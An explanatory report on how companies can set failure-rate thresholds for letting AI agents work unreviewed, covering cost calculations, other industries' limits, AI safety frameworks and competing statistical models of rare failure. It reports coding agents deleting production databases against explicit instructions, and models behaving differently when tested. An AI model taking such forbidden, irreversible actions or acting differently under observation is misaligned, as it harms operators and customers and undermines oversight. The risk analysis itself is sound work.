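# Setting reliability thresholds for autonomous AI when models of rare failure cannot be told apart

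## What an autonomy threshold is and why rare failures decide it

An autonomy threshold is a rule for deciding which tasks an AI system may carry out without a human checking each one. Such rules are needed mainly for AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to run code, edit files, send messages and place orders, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. A company that uses an agent has to decide which work its staff will check before it takes effect. Checking everything takes time and removes much of the reason for using an agent, but if nobody checks, the company learns of mistakes only after they have done damage.

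An AI agent that changes a program or data customers are using can propose each change for an engineer to approve or reject, or it can make the change itself. *Choose a permission mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes both arrangements and several in between for its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Another setting allows nearly all actions, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Each setting amounts to an autonomy threshold, but one based on the kind of action rather than an estimate of how often the agent fails.

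People loosen these settings with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (around 9% of turns, against 5% for new users), so some of them had probably switched from approving actions in advance to monitoring the work. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default on its individual and team plans. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Human review also often misses dangerous commands, however. 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of those that experimenters slipped into their sessions.

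### Why average performance does not settle it

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire live database and the backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It did this with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents.

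An average success rate is almost no help in predicting an event like this, since one such deletion among ten thousand good changes lowers the average by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Small differences between high success rates also matter a great deal when the volume of work is large. At a million tasks a day, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time fails 10,000 times a day, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times. A short test can easily miss this difference, because the 99% agent has better than a one-in-three chance of a perfect score on 100 independent tasks. For the largest systems, tests are even smaller relative to use. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that developers may test an AI model on thousands of examples, while the same model may process billions of queries a day in public use.

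The average also lumps trivial failures together with ruinous ones. In a sample of 998,481 agent actions that Anthropic drew from its customers' traffic, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A typical irreversible action was an email to a customer. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the actions without seeing the customers' full systems. But if the 0.8% figure is right, a million actions a day would include 8,000 irreversible ones. Anthropic warned that its reassuring averages could hide risky deployments.

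### The vocabulary of rare events

Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 10 hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, would call 10 hours the agent's 50% time horizon. Nobody would let this agent do 10-hour tasks without review, but people might let it do much shorter tasks unreviewed, because it nearly always gets those right. Suppose also that skipping human review of one task saves $5 and that an uncaught failure costs $500.

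A probability distribution lists every possible outcome and its probability. For one short task, the list has two entries, success and failure. For a year of such tasks, the list is long because the total loss could be $0, $500, $1,000, and so on. The tail is the part of the distribution containing the rare outcomes. For an agent this good at short tasks, failures are in the tail.

The expected value of a gamble is its average result over many repetitions, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the products. If the agent fails on one short task in 1,000, the expected loss from skipping a review is $500 × 0.001, or 50 cents, far less than the $5 saved. If it fails on one in 50, the expected loss is $10, twice the saving. Success rates of 99.9% and 98% both look excellent in an ordinary test report, but skipping reviews for the second agent loses money on average.

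Expected value reduces the whole distribution to one number, and people who deal with disasters usually want to know more. The exceedance probability is the probability that losses in a year are greater than a given amount. The return period expresses the same information as a length of time, calculated as one divided by the annual probability. Most people know it from the "100-year flood", a term many have misunderstood. The United States Geological Survey's *Floods* explains that a 100-year flood is one with a 1% chance of happening in any year. One would expect 10,000 of them over a million years, but two can occur in successive years. The chance of at least one in 30 years is about 26%.

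The same arithmetic applies to agents. An agent with a failure rate of one in 1,000 tasks can fail on its first task, and if the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in the first 1,000 is about 63%. But the tasks may not be independent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, warns that many agents running on the same underlying AI model can fail together. This leaves the expected number of failures unchanged but makes a day with very many failures more likely. Anyone setting a threshold for a large fleet of agents would therefore want the exceedance probability as well as the expected loss.

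### Failure, reliability and safety

Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intended. A system can fall short by making a mistake, such as misreading a date or writing code with a bug. It can also take an action that nobody wanted, such as going around a restriction to finish the job. Researchers call a system misaligned when it has a lasting tendency to behave against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Both mistakes and unwanted actions count as failures for an autonomy threshold, because the $500 is lost either way.

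Some real incidents are both errors and unwanted actions. The OECD entry attributes the PocketOS deletion to the agent's misreading of a routine task, which makes it an error. But Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had been instructed not to run destructive commands unless somebody explicitly asked, which makes the deletion an unwanted action too. A similar case from July 2025 is closer to an unwanted action. Nolan (2025), a reporter at *Fortune*, described how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite explicit orders to wait for human approval.

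The distinction still matters for measurement, because a test that scores finished tasks will catch honest errors on those tasks but may miss a forbidden step along the way. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers may observe a lower rate of unwanted actions in the laboratory than occurs in the field.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure these things separately. It draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where engineers set explicit limits on catastrophic failure, and splits reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics. The team tested 15 AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks.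 τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had verified as free of errors. The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions, and again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate faults in their tools.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result, same mix of actions, same order of actions and similar cost on every run | Low consistency of results in all models; the mix of actions varied less than their order |
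| Robustness | Performance under tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and changed formats; rewording still upset many |
| Predictability | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success; whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures; a combined score | The first improved noticeably in recent models; the second improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
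| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the harm is when it does | Far fewer violations in recent models; severe ones rare |

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability will take care of itself as AI models get better. They accept that an agent that never fails is trivially reliable, but say that current agents are a long way from perfect.

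To measure how consistent an agent's results are, they take its success rate *p* on each task over repeated runs, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but only the first lets a company find out which tasks go wrong and send those to a reviewer. This difference directly affects where a threshold can go, and it explains their remark that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when a person checks its output, yet unacceptable on its own.

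This study defines safety narrowly, as how much harm the agent does when it fails. The safety score is one minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall reliability score because violations are tail events that an average would hide. That is sensible, but the safety score has the same problem. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does the gravest kind of harm in the other 1% would still score 0.99. The samples are also small. A violation that occurs once in 1,000 runs would have only about a 12% chance of appearing in the 130 repeated runs on τ-bench. The study is therefore good evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy, but weak evidence about how often the rarest failures happen.

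Reliability is necessary for safe autonomy but not sufficient. An agent can be consistent, robust and well aware of its own limits while it pursues goals its user does not share, and Rabanser and colleagues worry that companies will treat a good reliability score as permission to deploy too early. Unreviewed work requires a low failure rate, but it still requires sandboxes, monitoring and incident reports as well.

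### When several models fit the same results

To estimate a failure rate too low to observe directly, an analyst fits a statistical model, here a formula for the probability of failure on each kind of task, and extrapolates beyond the test results. The estimate is uncertain in two ways. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in the formula. For example, an analyst may be confident that success falls along a certain kind of curve as tasks get longer but not know how steep the curve is. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the curve itself. More data of the same kind will steadily reduce parameter uncertainty but may do little about structural uncertainty, because two different curves can nearly coincide across the tested range and separate only beyond it.

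Hydrologists face the same difficulty when they estimate a 1,000-year flood from a few decades of records. USGS notes that even the estimated level of the 100-year flood changes as new data come in. In a closer parallel, Anthropic found that the riskiest queries in its tests of language models followed a power law, and used it to extrapolate, for example, from samples of 900 queries to samples of 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Although that is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, a factor of ten is also the difference between 1,000 failures a day and 10,000. The forecasts also depend on the assumption that the power law continues to hold.

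Decision theorists call the analyst's situation ambiguity, meaning that several probability distributions are reasonable and there is no basis for choosing among them. Daniel Ellsberg made the idea famous in 1961 with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability distribution can explain this preference, because red and black would both need to have less than an even chance in the second urn.

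Setting an autonomy threshold is often like drawing from the second urn. Suppose several models all match the test results of the agent in the example and put its success rate on 10-hour tasks at one half. On short tasks, one model implies one failure in every 1,000 and another implies one in every 50. Skipping review is plainly worth it if the first model is right but loses money if the second is, and the test results give no reason to prefer either. Somebody must still decide which tasks the agent may do alone, and the problem is how to decide well when the data support several models that disagree only about rare failures.

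## Working out the tolerable failure rate

The tolerable failure rate is the highest probability of failure per task at which a company will let an agent work without review. It depends on what a review costs, what an uncaught failure costs and how much harm people are prepared to accept. Test results don't affect these, so the company can and should set the rate before testing starts. Otherwise, a team whose agent has just failed 1.5% of its tests will be tempted to find reasons why 2% is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives such motivated reasoning as one argument for setting limits in advance.

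### Break-even

The simplest method is to find the failure rate at which the expected loss from skipping a review equals the saving. If the agent fails with probability *p*, an uncaught failure costs *L*, and a review costs *s*, then skipping the review saves money on average as long as *p* × *L* is less than *s*. The break-even failure rate is therefore *s* / *L*. For the agent in the example, that is $5 / $500, or 1%.

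At a 1% failure rate, failures cost the company as much as it saves, so 1% is an upper limit and would make a poor target. At 0.5%, leaving 10,000 tasks unreviewed would save $50,000 and failures would cost $25,000.

The formula assumes that a reviewer would have caught every failure, which gives the stricter limit of 1%. If reviewers catch only a share *c* of failures, skipping the review adds only *c* × *p* × *L* to the expected loss, and the break-even rate rises to *s* / (*c* × *L*). The rate is 2% with reviewers who catch half of all failures, and over 7% with reviewers as poor as Anthropic's paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. But a company with reviewers this poor should probably improve its reviews before it abandons them.

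Break-even works for losses that a company bears itself, can afford and can repair. Suppose that a failure costing the company $500 also costs its customers $4,500. The break-even failure rate is still 1% if the company counts only its own loss, but it falls to $5 / $5,000, or 0.1%, if the company counts everyone's losses. Even using the lower rate means accepting that a dollar saved by the company makes up for a dollar lost by a customer who never agreed to the trade. Other fields sometimes add protections that a sum of costs leaves out. Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of the people affected as one possible criterion, and note that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

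Averages are a less reliable guide when a loss is irreversible. They work well for a company that can absorb each loss, because over many tasks the savings pay for the failures. But a company that loses its only copy of its customers' records may not stay in business long enough to collect those savings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique for this from IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment. An organisation works out its "risk bearing capacity", which is how much risk it can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. The paper also warns that cost-benefit analysis, which includes break-even, suits safety-critical work badly when uncertainty is high, partly because it deals poorly with harms that nobody can put a price on.

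The break-even calculation also does not account for whether failures come singly or together. At 10,000 tasks a day and a 1% failure rate, a company might see about 100 failures every day, or none for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth. The average is the same, but in the second case the company loses $5 million in a day, and probably more, because staff who can repair 100 failures a day cannot repair 10,000.

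### A harm budget

When a failure could injure someone or do other damage that money cannot repair, a company can start by deciding how many harmful events it will accept in a year (*H*). It then estimates how many tasks the agent will do in a year (*N*) and the chance that a failure causes harm (*q*). The tolerable failure rate is *H* / (*N* × *q*).

Suppose a group of clinics uses an agent to send patients 200,000 messages a year about appointments and medicines. Most failures are harmless, such as a duplicate reminder, but the clinics estimate that one failure in 100 would hurt a patient. If they accept hurting one patient a year, the tolerable failure rate is 1 / (200,000 × 0.01), or 0.05%, which is one message in 2,000. At the 1% rate from the other company's break-even calculation, they would expect to hurt 20 patients a year.

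The clinics need to be clear about what "one a year" means. At a failure rate of 0.05%, they should expect an average of one harmful event a year, but if the events are independent, there is about an 8% chance of three or more in a given year. The clinics' managers may have meant that a year with any harmful event should be unusual, say one year in ten. The average would then have to fall to about 0.105 events a year, and the tolerable failure rate to roughly one message in 19,000, which is almost ten times lower than 0.05%.

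Under a harm budget, the tolerable failure rate also falls as use grows, while the break-even rate stays the same. If the clinics double the number of messages, they must halve the failure rate to keep the number of patients harmed from rising. The least certain input is usually *q*, because a new system has no record of how often its failures do harm. Companies can estimate *q* from incidents with older systems or from the error records of the staff who used to do the work, and should choose a high estimate if they are unsure.

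A company can calculate both rates and adopt the lower one. In the $5 and $500 example, only the company loses money from failures, and it can afford and repair them, so the tolerable rate remains 1%.

### How other fields chose their numbers

Civil aviation has the best-known figure. Koessler and colleagues report that under US rules, failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this from a harm budget. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused around a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new aircraft should do no worse, which allowed one systems accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a number they called arbitrary,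 and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each. The clinics could divide their budget in the same way among wrong doses, messages to the wrong patient and any other harmful failures they can list.

Industrial control engineers use IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems such as the automatic shutdown on a chemical reactor. It defines four safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one below.

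| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the system must act (rarely needed systems) | Chance of dangerous failure per hour (systems in frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

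Engineers choose the level by how much the safety system has to reduce the risk. If a tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and the operator will accept one burst in 5,000 years, the shutdown system may fail on at most one occasion in 500, which puts it at level 2. This is again a harm budget, with emergencies in place of tasks. The example agent's 1% limit falls on the boundary between levels 1 and 2, but the comparison is loose because the per-occasion figures apply to systems that have to act no more than about once a year.

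Nuclear regulators have compared the risks from reactors with risks people already live with. In a 1986 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal came to about 5 in 10 million a year. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators use two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public, per plant per year. A risk above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of more would far outweigh the benefit. An autonomy threshold could have a similar middle zone, where the agent works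 unreviewed only after the company has added every cheap safeguard it can find.

Insurers have to plan for many losses at once. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to have at least a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next 12 months, which leaves at most a one-in-200 chance of ruin. The percentage is a political compromise, since more capital would protect policyholders better but make insurance more expensive. The test is useful here because it applies to the whole year's losses. Suppose a company can afford to lose $1 million a year to its agent's failures, and the agent does 100,000 tasks a year and normally fails on 0.9% of them, which costs about $450,000. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update will cause 3,000 extra failures, costing another $1.5 million. The average failure rate rises only to 0.93%,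 still under the break-even limit, but the company fails a one-in-200 test because it now has a one-in-100 chance of losing more than it can afford.

These fields all start from the harm that people already accept, or at least put up with, and work back to a failure rate for the machine. None of them derived its limit from what the machine could achieve in tests. Their numbers do not carry over to AI agents. One in a billion per flight hour is the limit for accidents that kill hundreds of people, and a company that required the same rate of an agent filing invoices would never use the agent.

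### What AI rules ask for

As of early December 2026, no major AI law or company framework appears to set a maximum failure rate for an agent's tasks. Most of them address catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons, and define their limits by what a model can do. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by capabilities, estimates of risk or other measures. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary.

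The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to the methods above. It offers companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting assumed that this meant about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can use either a word such as "moderate" or a percentage range. They must also define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. A company can go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin.

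That margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for people getting around safeguards, and for weaknesses in the assessment, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been. A company whose statistical models gave tenfold different estimates of rare failures could reasonably treat the difference as such a weakness and widen its margin. The Code does not require this, and it does not specify how large the margin should be or how to combine conflicting estimates.

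Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, matches capability thresholds with safety measures. The threshold most relevant to agents covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. For these, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely. The policy gives no figure for "substantially", and the numbers it does contain measure capability. For example, one threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports explaining whether its models' benefits justify the risks. When outside experts review a report, Anthropic asks them where they disagree with its main claims, but the policy has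 no rule for what to do when statistical models conflict.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic made a firmer commitment in earlier versions of the policy, which was to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace.

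OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also uses capability levels. Under it, the company must have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before it releases a model with a "High" capability, and also during development for a "Critical" one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which OpenAI defined as the ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Constantin also put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A break-even calculation could use that kind of figure for the cost of review, but it would also need a cost of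 failure.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on "critical capability levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave a framework that appears to be Google DeepMind's a score of 4% for how well it sets a risk tolerance. The assessors objected that terms such as "severe harm" and "acceptable" risk were too vague to guide a decision, and that the company had no criteria for the risk of misaligned AI. They wanted the company to state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity, measured in lives or economic damage.

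On 29 September 2026, six companies in the United States signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. These controls and audits determine who checks an AI system, but do not by themselves settle how often it may fail.

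The government's separate process for reviewing new AI models before release is no more informative. In September, the advocacy group ARI and its allies wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework behind this process (ARI, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, complains that the government sets the standards for release "in near-total secrecy".

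A company deploying an agent will therefore find plenty of advice on which safeguards to consider, but will have to work out the tolerable failure rate itself.

### The argument over numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues make the fullest case for numerical risk limits. A capability threshold identifies a dangerous ability without stating how much harm is acceptable, so outsiders cannot tell whether its safeguards are strong enough. A limit on the probability and severity of harm can be compared with what the public tolerates elsewhere, and it helps a company spend its safety money where it prevents the most harm. It also lets engineers replace one safeguard with a better one. Ziosi and colleagues also criticize capability thresholds, which they say often neglect the setting in which people use a system. They worry, too, about companies that judge a new model only by the risk it adds to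 a baseline, such as a competitor's model. If the baseline keeps rising, the total risk can climb without any single release looking unacceptable.

The usual objection to setting a numerical failure rate is false precision, and Koessler and colleagues largely accept it. They consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for any decision, and recommend that companies use numerical limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, then rely on those thresholds for most decisions. The EU's Code is structured similarly, and Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted it. AI companies have also made the objection themselves. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI doubts that structured arguments for a model's safety can easily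 become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

Practice in older industries also gives the sceptics some support. Aircraft and industrial engineers apply their failure probabilities to hardware, which breaks at random and at rates they can measure. For software, engineers in both fields must design and check more rigorously as the stakes rise, but they do not have to prove a failure rate. An AI agent is software, and is less predictable than the software those rules were written for.

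This objection is much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary work. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate a probability, but an agent that fails on 1% of short tasks will fail about ten times in 1,000 trials, and the company can count those failures and add up their cost. The clinics that want no more than one failure in 19,000 messages would find that rate hard to measure directly. They can still use the number to see how far their evidence falls short, which they could not do with a standard like "sufficiently minimized".

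A harder objection, raised by Koessler and colleagues, is that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates of risk. When several statistical models fit the same test results, a company can do this without falsifying anything. In the example, a manager who wants to skip reviews can report the model that implies one failure in 1,000, which passes a 1% limit, and leave out the one that implies one in 50. To prevent this, the company has to write down the limit, the models it will fit, and what it will do if the models disagree before it starts testing.

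## Fitting rival failure models to the same test results

Most of the argument about how to model agents' rare failures rests on METR's published test results. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026) reports that the tasks would take a skilled person from one second to more than 20 hours and fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. An agent typically attempts each task eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

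The human times are imprecise. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempted each task, but that 29% of the tasks have only an expert's estimate. Measured times are rarer for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

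The number of attempts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If an agent's attempts at the same task were independent, Nguyen and Fithian would expect about 60% of the sets of attempts to be unanimous (all passes or all failures), but 83% are. Repeating a task eight times therefore adds much less information than trying eight different tasks would.

### Four formulas for failure

In the formulas below, *t* is the length of a task in human working time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *S*(*t*) is its probability of success.

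| Model | Formula | Assumption about failure |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b) | Longer tasks are harder, and the odds of failure grow by the same factor with every doubling of length |
| Weibull | S(t) = exp(−ln 2 × (t/h)^k) | The agent can fail at any point, and the risk can fall or rise as the task goes on |
| Constant hazard | The Weibull formula with k = 1 | Every minute of a task carries the same risk |
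| Ceiling | S(t) = 0.995 / (1 + (t/h)^b) | As in the log-logistic model, but one attempt in 200 fails however easy the task |

METR uses the log-logistic model for its published time horizons. The model treats a task like an exam question, using length as the measure of difficulty, and doesn't describe what happens while the agent works. The number *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, doubling the length of a task doubles the odds of failure.

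The Weibull model comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machine parts last. Survival analysis centers on the hazard rate, the chance that something that has not failed yet will fail in the next moment. In the Weibull model, the hazard rises over time if the shape parameter *k* is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if *k* is below 1, so that the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

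Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest model, a constant hazard. An agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of small steps, that failing any step fails the whole task, and that an agent that reaches the last hour is as likely to fail in it as in the first. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 81% of two-hour tasks. The formula has one adjustable number where METR's has two, and Ord judged that it fitted METR's data about as well.

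Barry tried the ceiling model because agents occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial. The model assumes that some failures are unrelated to task length, such as those caused by a lost connection or a misread file name. The 0.995 figure was a loose choice, inspired by research estimating that people fail at between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks.

METR's data record whether an attempt failed but not when, so analysts have to infer the hazard by comparing tasks of different lengths. An apparent fall in the hazard is then hard to interpret because, as Ord pointed out in a footnote, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look the same. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, each kind has a constant hazard, and the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones when they take 10 hours. Its average success rate at 10 hours is 50%. At 20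 hours it succeeds on 81% and 1%, for an average of 41%, whereas a single constant hazard would give 25%. At 5 hours it averages 63%, against 71% for the single hazard. An analyst would find *k* below 1, which suggests a falling hazard, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that this kind of mixing occurs. An agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

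### The case against a constant hazard

Hamilton (2026) fitted the Weibull and log-logistic models to METR's data and found *k* below 1 for every AI model tested and for the human professionals. *k* was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for recent AI models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton interprets this to mean that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, whereas AI agents go on making errors at a higher rate. More powerful AI models had a lower hazard overall, but their *k* was not consistently lower. Hamilton warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the estimates for weak models, which fail almost at once, rest on very little information.

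The data did not clearly favour either curve. The Weibull model fitted better for seven AI models and the log-logistic for the other seven, while a combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. The two curves are almost identical in the middle, where most of the informative results lie, and differ only where an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Hamilton finds the Weibull account of failure more natural but does not claim that it is true.

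Ord accepted the result within two weeks and gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because *k* was below 1 for every AI model, by a statistically significant margin. The Weibull model's better fit did not persuade him, since a formula with an extra adjustable number always fits better. The result was bad news for anyone setting an autonomy threshold. If the hazard is highest at the start, a short task consists entirely of the riskiest part, and success on short tasks is lower than Ord's original model implied.

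Ord also calculated that, of the two remaining curves, the Weibull gives a 99% time horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic does. Ord leaned slightly towards the Weibull because it was more plausible before looking at the data, but considered 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". That preference rests on an argument about mechanism, which the mixing problem weakens. If much of the apparent fall in hazard comes from averaging over easy and hard tasks, the Weibull curve describes the task suite at least as much as the agent.

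### The example agent's horizons

The example agent succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks, so *h* is 600 minutes. *k* is 0.6, the value Ord reads as typical for AI agents, and *b* is 2 × ln 2 × *k*, or about 0.832, which makes the log-logistic and Weibull curves equally steep at 10 hours. Solving each formula for *t* gives the longest task on which the agent reaches a given success rate.

| Model | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Failure rate on a one-minute task |
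|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 193 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.12% |
| Log-logistic | 113 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 9 seconds | 0.49% |
| Ceiling | 110 minutes | About 1 minute | None | 0.98% |
| Weibull | 91 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 1.5% |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves would be very hard to tell apart in a test. Their success rates never differ by more than 3.3 percentage points on tasks of up to 30 hours, which is longer than anything in METR's suite as it stood in March. But at the tolerable failure rate of 1%, the agent could work alone on tasks nearly five times as long under the log-logistic model as under the Weibull. Skipping the review of a one-minute task saves $5, but the expected loss is $2.44 under the log-logistic model and $7.41 under the Weibull.

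The gap between the two models' horizons widens as the reliability standard rises. Each tenfold cut in the tolerable failure rate shortens the log-logistic horizon about 16-fold and the Weibull horizon about 46-fold. At 99.9% reliability, the Weibull horizon is only 0.7 seconds of human working time, so for practical purposes no tasks would qualify.

The Weibull model is more cautious than the ceiling model only until the required success rate reaches a point between 99.3% and 99.4%. At 99%, the ceiling model allows tasks about twice as long as the Weibull model does. From 99.5% upwards, the ceiling model allows no unreviewed work, because one attempt in 200 fails however short the task is. The clinics from the previous section, which could tolerate one failure in 2,000 messages, would have to rule out autonomy under the ceiling model, while the other two models would each give them a maximum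 task length. A company therefore needs to know its tolerable failure rate before it can tell which model is the most pessimistic.

Uncertainty about *k* can matter as much as the choice of curve. If *k* were 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for recent AI models, the Weibull 99% horizon would be 5.4 minutes instead of 31 seconds, a tenfold increase. More data of the ordinary kind should reduce this uncertainty, but a precise estimate of *k* would not show whether the Weibull formula is right.

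### Why Ord's gap is larger

In the example, the log-logistic 99% horizon is 4.6 times the Weibull one, well short of Ord's factor of 20. The example makes both curves equally steep at 10 hours. With real results, an analyst would fit each curve separately to all the tasks, and the slopes may differ at the median.

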